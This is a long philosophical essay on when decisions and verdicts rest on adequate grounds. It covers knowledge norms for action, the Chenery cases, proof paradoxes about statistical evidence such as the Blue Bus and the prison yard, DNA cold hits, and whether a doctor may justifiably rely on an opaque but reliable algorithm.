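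Asking whether a judge would have decided differently on different evidence is not enough to tell whether she decided because of the evidence, since people can have two motives, each of which would have been enough. The encyclopedia compares this to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle that could hold it up alone. A judge may follow the evidence and also be so prejudiced that she would have ruled against the tenant anyway. Her decision is based on the file, so it meets the definition, but the tenant can still object that she should not have been prejudiced.

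### Truth, justified belief or knowledge?

To order the tenant to pay, a judge has to treat the claim that the rent is unpaid as a reason. Philosophers disagree about what entitles her to do that. It might be enough that the claim is true or that she justifiably believes it, or she might have to know it.

Hawthorne and Stanley defend the last of these in *Knowledge and Action* (2008). They hold that you should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if you know it. They add that knowing it is also enough when the best option if the claim is true differs from the best option if it is false.

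Much of Hawthorne and Stanley's evidence comes from ordinary criticism. If Hannah follows a hunch about where a restaurant is and gets lost, her friend will complain that she didn't *know* it was down that street. They also describe a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Someone offers you a cent for your ticket, and you reason that since you will lose, a cent is better than nothing. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so this reasoning is absurd, even though its premise is almost certainly true. Their explanation is that you don't know you will lose, however likely it is. This point also matters for statistical evidence about people.

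Their rule allows people to act under uncertainty, because people can know the chances. In the three-drug case, Jill knows the odds for each drug and may act on them. Similarly, a doctor may be right to perform a dangerous operation that is worth the risk, but if the doctor does so on the ground that the patient will survive, the reasoning is bad even though the action is right.

Three cases help test the proposals. In the first, Hannah's hunch about the restaurant's location is correct. The other two come from Brown's (2008) *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*.

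A woman meeting her partner for lunch checks the railway's website, sees an express at 12.20 and leaves the office in time to catch it. She doesn't know that a hacker has replaced all the timetables with last season's. By luck, the old and new timetables both have an express at 12.20. Her belief that there is a 12.20 express is true and justified, but most philosophers would say it is not knowledge. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who made them famous in 1963. The mirage with water behind it is a much older example.

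In Brown's other case, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient anaesthetised, she stops to read the notes. A student asks whether she doesn't even know which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, because of what it would mean to take out the wrong one.

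| Case | May the person simply act on the claim? | If truth is enough | If justified belief is enough | If knowledge is necessary and enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah's lucky hunch | No | Yes | No | No |
| The hacked timetable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The surgeon before she checks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second column gives the verdicts that seem most natural, and none of the proposals matches all of them. Truth gives different verdicts on the lucky hunch and the surgeon. Justified belief differs only on the surgeon. This helps to explain why epistemologists were soon "lining up", as Littlejohn (2009) puts it in *On Treating Something as a Reason for Action*, to replace the knowledge rule with one based on justification.

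Hawthorne and Stanley would say that the traveller breaks the rule but has an excellent excuse. Brown replies that the traveller needs no excuse, because her partner, on hearing about the hacker, would not tell her that she should have left earlier. Brown also gives a reverse example, in which a man finds a shopping list that says "potatoes", goes to the shop for beer and comes home without potatoes. His children turn out to have written the list as a game, although the family really had run out. He can hardly defend himself by saying that he didn't *know* they needed potatoes.

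These are good objections, but the traveller's decision to leave when she did can be well-grounded even if Hawthorne and Stanley are right that only known facts are proper reasons. She does know that the website lists a train at 12.20, and by their standards she could have acted on that.

They offer their own counterexample to the view that justified belief is enough. A soldier, Mordechai, goes missing in a war. After five years his wife reasonably assumes he is dead and remarries, and then he comes home. He might fairly complain that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing. But her belief was false, so someone who thinks a reason must be true can explain his complaint just as well. To support a knowledge requirement in particular, the example would need a husband who had died and a wife who was right only by luck, and it is much less clear that anyone could complain then.

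### Why the surgeon should still check

The surgeon is the hardest case for Hawthorne and Stanley, who assign a probability of 1 to anything a person knows. On their view, if she knows that the left kidney is the diseased one, the notes cannot change her choice, and reading them is a waste of time.

One of their replies to cases like this is that people can lose knowledge when a lot depends on it. Perhaps the surgeon knew at lunch which kidney it was and no longer knows in the operating theatre. This is a strange thing to say about someone who has forgotten nothing, and it cannot explain similar cases where little is at stake. Brown's Liz knows that she was born in England, but it would still be silly for her to accept a bet that pays a million-millionth of a penny if she was born there and costs her £3 if she wasn't. Hawthorne and Stanley concede that the point about stakes does not help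 with such bets.

Their other reply is that a surgeon who didn't check would be acting correctly but showing a bad trait, since the same habit would lead to disaster on a day when she only thought she knew. Brown answers that if such a day could easily happen, she doesn't know now, and if it is very unlikely, the habit is hardly a fault, any more than crossing an apparently empty road is.

A simpler explanation may be that checking prevents enough harm to justify the time it takes. Suppose surgeons in her position are wrong about the side once in a thousand operations and that checking takes a minute. Over a thousand operations, the checks take less than 17 hours and save one patient from losing a healthy kidney. They are worth the time whether or not the surgeon "knew" the correct side in the other 999. If the patient were bleeding to death and the notes were in another building, she should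 operate at once on the same evidence.

Brown concludes that the standard for acting on a claim varies with the situation, sometimes lower than knowledge and sometimes higher. This is more complicated than a single rule, but it fits what surgeons ought to do. This is why the definition of a well-grounded decision requires evidence that is adequate given the stakes, rather than a fixed standard such as knowledge.

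### Wrong, or only undeserving of credit?

Kant's shopkeeper charges an inexperienced customer the proper price because honesty is good for business. He deserves no moral credit for this, but the customer gets everything he is entitled to. In his review *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the good publicity. Gibbard says the tyrant does what morality requires, but not for the reasons that make it required.

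In *Intention and Permissibility*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes using a moral principle beforehand, to guide what one does, from using it afterwards, to appraise how someone decided. He thinks people often confuse the two. Bad motives often matter only to the appraisal. Scanlon leaves open whether an agent's intention sometimes affects permissibility as well, and in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) he examines at length why permissibility can seem to depend on the agent's reasons. On this approach, the prejudiced judge's order was permissible, and we are criticizing how she reached it.

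Errol Lord links duty and reasons more closely. Way and Whiting (2016), in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, set out his argument in roughly these steps:

1. If you ought to do something, you are able to do it for the right reasons, which are the ones that make it your duty.
2. You are able to do it for those reasons only if they fall within your perspective, for instance because you know them.
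3. So if you ought to do something, the reasons that make it your duty fall within your perspective.

Lord supports the first step by appealing to credit. People deserve credit for doing what they ought when they do it for the right reasons, and Lord finds it implausible that anyone could have a duty without being able to earn credit for fulfilling it.

The argument requires only that people *can* act for the right reasons, not that they do. The prejudiced judge could have ruled because of the file, so on Lord's view she had a duty to order payment, though she deserves no credit for fulfilling it. The argument counts against objectivism because a judge with no file could not rule in the landlord's favor for the right reasons, even if the rent was unpaid.

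Way and Whiting reply with the example of a doctor who has two drugs and can give only one. She knows that one would save her patient's life and that the other would only relieve the pain. She does not know that she is unable to give the life-saving drug. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so she ought to give the painkiller. But since she thinks that she could save the patient, choosing the painkiller would be callous. She therefore has a duty that she cannot earn credit for fulfilling.

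One might answer that she ought to *try* to give the life-saving drug. Way and Whiting reply with a case in which saving the patient is worth 1, relieving the pain is worth 0.8, and, given what she knows, there is a 70% chance that she can give the life-saving drug. Trying to give it has an expected value of only 0.7, so she ought to give the painkiller, yet they think giving the painkiller would still be callous if she reasonably believes that she can save the patient. That is open to doubt, since a doctor who chose the painkiller for its higher expected value would seem sensible. Their original example is stronger, and it seriously weakens the claim that every duty comes with a chance of credit.

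This leaves open what the judge owed the tenant. A shopkeeper owes customers the right price, whatever his motives, but a judge owes the parties a decision based on the evidence as well as a correct order. The prejudiced judge did not give the tenant such a decision, and neither did her colleague who tossed the coin. Scanlon's distinction can accommodate this, because deciding on the evidence is itself something a judge can do or fail to do. People who owe others a certain result therefore lose only credit when they act on a bad basis, but for people who owe others a proper judgement, a bad basis can be a breach of duty. The tenant can complain that nobody judged his case, even while admitting that he owes the rent.

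### The same order on new grounds

American courts faced a real version of this problem in the 1940s. The managers of a holding company had bought some of its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan that barred them from exchanging those shares for stock in the new company and required them to surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest (*Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, D.C. Circuit).

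In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Commission had based its order on what it took to be the courts' own rules about the duties of managers. The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that those rules did not support the order. Other findings might have justified it, but the Court treated this as immaterial because the Commission had not made them. Justice Frankfurter's opinion denied that the Court was insisting on formalities or elegantly written reasons. It required only that the grounds the Commission had acted on be sufficient to support the order.

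The Commission reconsidered the case and, in the words of the 1947 opinion, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time it relied on its own experience of reorganisations and on the standards in the statute, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order. The managers lost the same shares on the same terms, so the problem in 1943 had been the basis of the order, not its content.

Other institutions do not have to meet this standard. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that appeal courts may affirm a judgment even if the lower court's reasons were wrong. The 1943 ruling explains part of the difference. An appeal court can answer a legal question itself, so a lower court's bad argument for the right answer may do no harm. But the Court held that if Congress has left a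 policy choice to an agency, and the agency has not made that choice on proper grounds, judges cannot make it for the agency.

In 1947 the Commission may simply have found better arguments for what it already wanted to do, but a new basis for a decision can be genuine. On causal theories of the basing relation, a person can form a belief for one reason and later hold it for another, provided that the new reason now sustains it. Similarly, the Commission's second order rested on its new grounds if the Commission would have dropped the order had those grounds turned out to be weak. Its published opinion could not prove that it would have done so. Courts usually judge an agency by the reasons in its record, so a prejudiced official who writes a faultless opinion may escape notice. Requiring reasons at the time of the decision still helps, because it gives the people affected something definite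 to challenge and makes it harder to invent a justification once they sue.

The American Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, however, tells courts to take account of whether an error was prejudicial. If every mistake in an agency's reasoning were fatal, courts would constantly send cases back only to receive the same decision with a date corrected. This rule is compatible with the Chenery rulings. A wrong date that influenced nobody leaves the basis of the decision intact, whereas the Commission's mistake about the managers' duties was the basis of its first order. Cases are harder when an agency gives four good reasons and a bad one. The court then has to ask whether the agency would clearly have decided the same way without the bad reason, which is a different question from whether somebody could have defended the result.

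For some errors, American courts do not ask whether the error affected the verdict. If the judge in a criminal trial was biased, they do not treat the bias as harmless, however strong the evidence against the defendant was.

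## When a high probability is not enough: evidence from statistics

An unbiased judge can read the whole file, base the decision on it, and still seem to lack good grounds if the file contains only a statistic. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a famous example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers gave out no tickets, so nobody can prove payment with a stub. They sue one spectator, John, for getting in without paying. The chance that he did so is 50.1%, and a claimant in a civil case normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than false, so it seems that the organisers should win. They could then sue the other 999 on the same evidence and win every time, although 499 spectators had paid.

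Most people think that John should not lose the case. They are much less troubled by holding him liable if a steward testifies that she saw him climb the fence, even if stewards are right about such things only 70% of the time. Yet if only 300 of the 1,000 spectators had paid, the probability that John had not paid would also be 70%, and it would still seem wrong to hold him liable on that basis.

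In the Blue Bus case, a bus injures someone and nobody sees its colour, but the Blue Bus company runs 70% of the buses in the area. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare this with a case in which a witness says the bus was a Blue Bus, and she is right 70% of the time when she says this. Courts will accept the witness's word as evidence, but usually not the market share.

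In the prison-yard case, 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and one stands aside, but nobody can tell which one. A prosecutor charges a prisoner picked at random. He is 99% likely to be guilty, but convicting him on that basis seems outrageous. Yet many people would convict him if an eyewitness who was at most 99% accurate identified him as an attacker.

Real courts have faced this problem. In 1941 a bus forced a driver in Winthrop, Massachusetts, into a parked car. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company, Rapid Transit, had a line on that street. As Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), she lost her case against the company, and the state's highest court agreed that "mathematical chances" in her favour were not enough. Psychologists have found the same preference for witnesses over statistics in experiments, and Lewis Ross (2021) notes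 that they call it the Wells effect.

Statistics raise a difficulty when someone uses them to conclude that a particular person did something wrong. People are happy to act on statistics in other settings. A doctor may prescribe a drug because it helps 70% of patients, and anyone may avoid sandwiches from a delicatessen with a bad record.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, such cases are a key challenge to the view that probability theory can model legal proof. Some philosophers think we should give up the intuition. Krauss (2022), for example, argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that statistics can be enough for a verdict. Steele and Colyvan, in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, instead trace the unease to uncertainty about the single statistical model behind the probability. That is a sensible worry about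 real cases, since we don't know Rapid Transit's share of the traffic at that hour. But it doesn't explain our unease about the prison yard, where we know exactly how many prisoners took part.

### A causal link to the defendant

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes a driver who swerves to avoid a weaving taxi and breaks both legs. Red Cab owned six in ten of the taxis in town that night, and Green Cab owned the rest. Thomson agrees that we should be 60% confident that Red Cab was responsible. But the driver lacks individualised evidence, which Thomson takes to be evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the supposed fact that the defendant caused the harm.

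Red Cab's share of the taxis has no explanatory connection with this accident, but some other evidence would. If a witness said that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If it emerged that Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening and it had turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain the driving. If a red taxi with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, the driver's drunkenness would explain both accidents.

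On this account, statistical evidence can also be individualised. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial make-up from the local population, that difference can be individualised evidence for a rejected applicant, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection.

Thomson thinks that the causal link matters because without it a correct verdict is correct only by luck. In her example, Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. He tells Bert that he *knows* Bert will lose and that it's silly to keep the tickets. If Bert tears them up and then learns that Alfred was relying only on the odds, Bert can complain whether or not he would have won. A guilty verdict is more serious than Alfred's claim, because officials will punish the defendant on the basis of it. So Thomson is sympathetic to requiring that a jury have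 facts that guarantee guilt, and that it be surer of having them when a mistake would be worse.

Smith objects that the causal link is missing whenever a witness lies, yet a court with no reason to doubt the witness may still rely on her. This would refute a rule that required an actual link, but Thomson's rule concerns how confident jurors are that there is a link, and they can reasonably be confident of one even when a witness's lie goes undetected. It is harder for Thomson to explain why we should insist on a link even when it makes the verdict no more likely to be correct. She herself calls this a very hard question, and her appeal to luck will persuade only those who already think that a lucky verdict is unjust.

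### Sensitivity to the truth

Enoch and colleagues distinguish statistical evidence from other evidence by asking what we would have believed if the facts had been different. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. As with Hawthorne and Stanley's lottery, you can't know from the odds alone that your ticket has lost, even if its chance of winning was one in a million. Suppose instead that your ticket had a better chance, one in a thousand, and that you have read different winning numbers in the newspaper. Allowing for misprints, the chance that you won is again one in a million, but this time you know that you lost. If you had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers, whereas the odds would have been the same whether you won or lost.

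The same test distinguishes the two Blue Bus cases. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have called it a Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have run 70% of the buses. Likewise, if the accused prisoner had stood aside, nearly all the others would still have attacked, and the court would still have convicted him.

Cohen's own figures raise a problem for this account. Suppose that John is one of the 501 who didn't pay. If he had paid, 500 of the 1,000 spectators would have paid, so the chance that he was a gatecrasher would have been exactly 50%, which is not enough to find against him. A finding against him is therefore sensitive, but it seems no fairer than it would be if only 300 had paid.

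Smith describes a similar case, in which 100 people walk out of a shop with televisions during a riot and only one of them has paid. The police stop one of the 100, Joe, and know nothing else about him. Suppose he stole his television on impulse when he saw the looting, and would otherwise have gone home without one. If he had not stolen it, the evidence against him would not have existed. The evidence is therefore sensitive to his guilt, but it would still be wrong to convict him on it.

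In Smith's reverse case, a witness saw a Blue Bus but has a secret grudge against the company and would have blamed it whichever bus she saw. Her evidence is therefore insensitive, yet a court that doesn't know about the grudge can properly accept it. Enoch and colleagues reply that good testimony is sensitive, but even good statistical evidence is not. Joe's case counts against their claim about statistical evidence.

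A court cannot tell whether its evidence is sensitive without first deciding what happened. Suppose two courts have identical files, but one has an honest witness and the other has a witness with a grudge that nobody could discover. A sensitivity rule would allow the first verdict but not the second. Anyone who thinks that a judge's duty depends on the evidence should reject such a rule, because it makes the duty depend on facts that the evidence doesn't reveal. Sensitivity explains quite well why statistics make people uneasy, but judges cannot use it as a standard of proof.

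### Mistakes that need explaining

Smith proposes that a verdict against someone needs normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if it would be less normal, in the sense of needing more explanation, for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. If a witness says she saw a Blue Bus but the bus belonged to another company, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. If the only evidence is that Blue Bus ran most of the buses, and the bus belonged to another company, there is nothing further to explain. Likewise, the prisoner picked at random could just happen to be the one who stood aside.

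A court can apply this test to the evidence in front of it without deciding who is guilty. The witness with the secret grudge passes, because a mistake by her would also need explaining. Smith keeps the usual requirement of high probability and adds this test to it. A witness's mistake might need explaining and still be quite likely, because many things can go wrong with memory and eyesight.

Smith held that bare statistics cannot give normic support. Silva (2025), in *Legal Standards of Proof*, accepts some exceptions and tries to save the account by explaining them through what we know of people's goal-directed dispositions. Suppose a man is trying to set a record for sneaking into rodeos and has sneaked into all of the last 200. If he paid this time, we would want to know why. With this change, Smith's account no longer supports a general ban on statistics. It also gives more weight to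 a person's past conduct, which criminal courts have traditionally been reluctant to use as evidence of guilt.

Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge. Many epistemologists think that to know something, one must be able to rule out the relevant ways it could be false, though one may ignore far-fetched ones. Moss argues that statistics about a group cannot rule out the possibility that the defendant is an exception. She thinks that we often have a moral duty to keep that possibility in mind. A witness can rule it out, at least until cross-examination gives the court reason to take seriously the possibility that the witness is lying.

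This gives the intuitive verdict on Joe and on the witness with the grudge, but the result depends heavily on which possibilities count as relevant. If we could ignore a possibility merely because it was improbable, we could ignore the one innocent prisoner in a hundred. If improbability isn't enough, we need another reason to ignore the possibility that a witness is lying undetected, which may be more probable than the prisoner's innocence. Moss's moral duty provides a reason, but it makes the explanation partly moral. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* expresses doubt that any purely epistemic account, including one based on relevant alternatives, can solve the puzzle, and recommends looking to values instead.

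### DNA matches

All these accounts have to deal with DNA evidence. In a "cold hit", the police compare DNA from a crime scene with a database and find a match with someone they had no other reason to suspect. Di Bello's *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* discusses a 2005 Tennessee rape case, State v. Toomes, in which only the match connected the defendant to the crime. The probability that an unrelated person would match by coincidence was between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 185 billion, depending on the population used for comparison. The appeal court held that the match was enough evidence, given that the defence had not alleged a laboratory error and that nobody could have left the traces innocently.

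Matching a rare description does not always make guilt probable. Thomson imagines a witness who sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall man commit a murder. Only one man in ten million has all four features, and the defendant, Mullins, is one of them. If there are a billion men in the world, 100 of them fit the description, so on this evidence alone the chance that Mullins is the murderer is 1%.

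Thomson then supposes that the murderer also had a single eye in the middle of his forehead, as Mullins does, and that no more than one man in 100 billion has this feature. Mullins is now almost certainly the only man who fits. Thomson thinks this makes the evidence individualised, because Mullins's presence at the scene would explain what the witness saw and there is no other candidate. Her reasoning can also apply to a sufficiently rare DNA profile.

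A cold hit is also sensitive if the defendant is guilty, since his DNA would probably not have been at the scene if he had stayed away. But Smith accepts that a cold hit probably fails his test, because two people could share a profile by chance, with no special explanation needed. He leaves open whether this counts against the convictions or against his account.

Di Bello argues that if the possibility of coincidence rules out DNA evidence, as it does on Smith's account, it also rules out most of the evidence that courts use to identify people. There is no scientific basis for saying that fingerprints are unique, so two people might share them by chance. An eyewitness might pick out an innocent man who happens to look like the criminal. This objection is powerful when the witness has identified a stranger, but weaker when she has identified her brother, because a resemblance close enough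 to fool her would need an explanation.

Di Bello considers solving this by asking whether the *source* of the evidence would owe the defendant an explanation for a mistake. A witness who said "that's the man" would owe one, while an expert who reported only a match would not. But this test would still block convictions based on DNA or fingerprints, and it would reward witnesses for claiming more than they could know.

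The table shows whether each account would let a court rely on four kinds of evidence.

| What a verdict needs | Market share alone | Witness with a hidden grudge | Joe the impulsive looter | Cold DNA hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a causal link (Thomson) | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the profile is rare enough |
| Sensitivity (Enoch and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if he is guilty |
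| Normic support (Smith) | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Ruling out relevant alternatives (Moss) | No | Yes | No | Yes, if coincidence is too far-fetched to be relevant |

Thomson's and Moss's accounts fit these cases best, partly because "appropriate" causal connections and "relevant" alternatives can be interpreted flexibly. Smith's account is more exact, but DNA evidence is a serious problem for it.

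### What refusing statistics costs

Suppose that unidentified buses injure 100 people over several years, and that Blue Bus's buses injured 70 of them. If courts always hold Blue Bus liable, they will be wrong 30 times. If they never do, they will be wrong 70 times, because 70 people will lose their cases against the company that injured them. Ross argues that refusing to rely on the statistic can seriously wrong the people who were hurt.

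Enoch and colleagues ask which of two criminal justice systems you would choose for your children to live under. One convicts people only on evidence that meets a high epistemic standard, such as knowledge or sensitivity, while the other ignores such standards but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* develops this objection, and *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology* (2022) replies that epistemic standards matter to the legitimacy of criminal verdicts.

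The choice is less realistic than it sounds, because keeping the usual probability threshold and adding a further requirement, as Smith does, makes convictions harder to obtain and so will not lead courts to convict more innocent people. In the prison yard, the extra requirement protects one innocent prisoner and lets 99 guilty ones go. That may be too great a loss, but it would fall on the guard and future victims, not on wrongly convicted defendants.

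Enoch and colleagues conclude that courts should not care about knowledge for its own sake, but they still find a reason to be wary of statistics, which they adapt from Chris Sanchirico's argument about character evidence. For example, John may be deciding whether to buy a ticket at a stadium where 98% of the crowd are getting in without paying. If courts rely on that figure, he will lose his case whether he pays or not, so he may as well not pay. If they insist on cameras or witnesses, paying will probably protect him. In *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, Enoch and Fisher (2015) also use sensitivity to explain why people distrust statistics and incentives to justify that distrust.

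The argument works well for gatecrashers but less well for buses. If Blue Bus had to pay for every accident with an unidentified bus, it would still save money by preventing its own accidents. The other companies would have less reason to drive carefully. The argument also seems to count against evidence of motive, as Enoch and colleagues acknowledge, because a person's motive usually exists before he decides whether to commit the crime. Yet few people object to such evidence.

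Incentives do help to explain an exception that *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* describes. Courts sometimes treat statistical evidence as sufficient when people sue over exposure to harmful substances. Suppose 10 in 10,000 people normally develop a disease, but 25 in 10,000 do after exposure to a factory's chemical. On the simplest assumptions, the chemical caused 15 of those 25 cases, so there is a 60% chance that it caused any given patient's illness, and no test can show which cases it caused. The evidence is not sensitive, because each patient's evidence would have been the same if the chemical had not caused the illness. But making the factory pay gives it a good reason to reduce the exposure. Thomson might accept the evidence too, by treating the exposure, like the drunken party, as something that would explain the harm.

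If Thomson, Smith or Moss is right, a decision against someone can lack adequate grounds even though it is very probably correct and was made because of the evidence. On their views, the evidence must also bear on that person in the right way. The court that convicts the randomly chosen prisoner would have had the same evidence against the man who stood aside. A court that convicts has to say that this prisoner took part, whereas a doctor who prescribes a drug that helps 70% of patients doesn't have to claim that it will help this one. Whether the evidence bears on the person in the right way is also a question when officials use a risk score to judge what a defendant will do.

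The incentive account supports this conclusion less strongly, because it places the problem in the effects of a general rule, not in the grounds for any one verdict. It would allow the conviction if relying on statistics had no bad effects on how prisoners behaved. An innocent prisoner could then complain that the court had made a mistake, but not that it had convicted him without good enough grounds.

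## Can a reliable process that nobody can explain justify a belief?

Statistics can describe a source of information as well as a group of people. Suppose a hospital has a computer program that picks one of two drugs for each patient and has nearly always picked the right one. Its makers can print out every number in it, but nobody can understand how it gets from a patient's records to a choice of drug. Such a program is called an opaque algorithm. A doctor who believes its latest answer may have no grounds for doing so except the program's track record.

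Philosophers first used cases without computers to ask whether unexplained reliability is enough for justification. Richard Feldman describes an expert and a novice bird-watcher who get an equally good look at a woodpecker and immediately believe that it is one. The expert's belief is justified. The novice's belief is true but unjustified, because the novice doesn't know what woodpeckers look like and has jumped to a conclusion.

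Evidentialists explain the difference by what the two people know. Both saw the bird equally well, but only the expert knew what woodpeckers look like. Process reliabilists, who judge a belief by how often the process behind it yields true beliefs, explain the difference by how the two people formed their beliefs. The expert's way of recognising birds usually leads to true beliefs, but excited guessing doesn't.

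Alvin Goldman, who set out the theory in 1979, was vague about how often a process must be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the figure well above half but not necessarily at 100%. Some reliabilists count how often the process has been right, while others ask how often it would be right across a range of possible situations. Even perfect logic can lead from false beliefs to false conclusions, so for inference Goldman also requires that the starting beliefs be justified. Similarly, an excellent program may pick the wrong drug if someone has typed in the wrong blood type.

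Beddor (2026) points out in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that reliabilism explains why justification is worth having. We want true beliefs, and reliable processes tend to produce them. But the bird-watcher example doesn't show that reliabilism is correct, because the expert has good evidence as well as a reliable method. A better test case is someone who is reliable but has no reason to think so.

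### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant whose hunches are always correct. Norman has never checked his hunches and has no evidence that he does or doesn't have this power. One day he has a hunch that the American president is in New York, and he believes it. A reliable process produced this belief, so process reliabilism counts it as justified.

BonJour thinks this is wrong whatever Norman believes about himself. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to, and so that belief cannot support his belief about the president. If he doesn't believe it, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the idea as an unfounded hunch.

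In a similar example from Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly fixes a very accurate thermometer to the scalp of a patient, Truetemp, and connects it to a device in his brain that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp later finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes it without checking. He is right, but he has no reason to think that he can judge temperatures more precisely than anyone else.

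Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on experience, and call a belief unjustified if it came from a process similar to one on the bad list. Clairvoyance resembles other powers that most people distrust, which would explain the usual reaction to Norman. The suggestion may not explain the reaction to Truetemp as well, since nobody has experience of thermometers wired to brains. It also explains why people withhold the word "justified" but does not show that they are right to do so.

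Jack Lyons thinks the problem is where these abilities came from. On his view, a belief that isn't based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. An implant doesn't develop that way. Lyons imagines a species that has evolved reliable clairvoyance, and finds its members' hunches justified. Beddor questions whether origins matter so much, and imagines a member of the species who was born without the power but, an hour after birth, gained an even more reliable one from radioactive waste. It would be odd if that difference made her hunches unjustified for the rest of her life.

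Other reliabilists accept that Norman needs evidence. For Juan Comesaña, a belief is justified only if it is based on evidence and forming such a belief on such evidence is reliable. Goldman later explored a similar view, on which the person's total evidence must support the belief and a reliable process must have produced it. Norman's belief is unjustified on both views. The drawback is that both rely on the notion of evidence, and Goldman had originally hoped to explain justification without notions that themselves need explaining. Beddor still considers some combination of evidence and reliability the most promising approach.

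### Which process should we count?

Conee and Feldman raise a different difficulty in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near his house. We could describe the process behind his belief as perception, as vision or as seeing a maple tree in bright sunshine, and each of these is right a different proportion of the time. We can't use reliabilism to tell whether the belief is justified until someone specifies which description to use. If the description is as broad as "vision", expert and novice bird-watchers count as equally reliable. If it is narrow enough, the process happens only once, so it is perfectly reliable if that one belief is true and completely unreliable if it is false.

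Some reliabilists turn to psychology and count only features that help to cause the belief, which at least excludes irrelevant ones such as the colour of Smith's socks. Others rely on common sense. When Martin Jönsson showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had done it, they tended to choose the same verbs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Goldman's reply that we can often judge a process reliable without describing it exactly. For example, Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her shots at the local gym, using roughly the same technique each time. Her friend Henry, who has watched her, can conclude that the technique is fairly reliable even though he can't describe it in detail.

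This is encouraging for anyone who relies on an opaque program, since Henry can tell that Geraldine's technique works without knowing how. But he has only seen her shoot in the gym, so he can't use his 80% to predict whether she will score outdoors in a high wind. The same problem arises with a program, even if its code never changes. It may be right more often about young patients than about old ones, or in one hospital than in another, and a doctor has to decide which of these records applies to her patient.

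### Being reliable and having evidence of it

A process can be reliable without anyone having evidence that it is, and this matters when Norman has to act. Suppose he must get an urgent message to the president and can send only one courier. The president's published diary places the president in Washington, so on Norman's evidence he should send the courier there, although the president is actually in New York and the message won't arrive. Now suppose Norman has spent a year writing down his hunches and checking them against the next day's newspapers, and all 300 were correct. He should then send the courier to New York. He still can't explain his power, so the record changed what he should do by giving him evidence that the power works.

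The same holds for Jill in the three-drug case. Suppose she now has an opaque program that picks either B or C as the cure. The table shows her evidence-relative duty, assuming that "reliable" means reliable enough to be worth the risk.

| | Jill has good evidence that the program is reliable | Jill has no such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **The program is reliable** | Follow it | Give drug A |
| **The program is unreliable** | Follow it | Give drug A |

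Suppose the program is reliable, but Jill received it without any documents or test results. If she follows it, John will be cured, but she will have gambled with his life just as if she had picked B without the program. Now suppose instead that the program passed years of careful tests, but someone corrupted it last night without leaving a trace. Jill follows it and John dies. In the fact-relative sense she ought to have done something else, but she did what her evidence supported.

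Process reliabilism has trouble with the corrupted program too. If the process is running the program in its present state, it is unreliable, so on this theory Jill's belief in the program's answer is unjustified. Epistemologists call an extreme version of this the new evil demon problem. Beddor imagines a woman, Renée, whose life seems ordinary but whose every perception is an illusion produced by a demon. Most people think she is justified in believing that there is a cup in front of her, even though her senses are unreliable.

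Some reliabilists reply that Renée is blameless but not justified, like a driver who speeds because the speedometer has failed without warning. Beddor objects that she seems to believe as she should, since denying that the cup is there or suspending judgement would be no better. The reliabilists' reply closely resembles the objectivist's claim that a doctor with misleading evidence acts wrongly but has an excuse. Anyone who rejects that claim will probably find the reply unsatisfying too.

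A reliabilist might handle the undocumented program by treating the output of any reliable process as evidence in its own right. Jill would then have a duty to follow the program if it was reliable and to give drug A if it wasn't, and she would have no way to tell which duty she had. Her duty would depend on a fact hidden from her, which is what evidence-relative duty was meant to avoid. So even if process reliabilism is right about justified belief, a well-grounded decision also requires evidence that the process is reliable.

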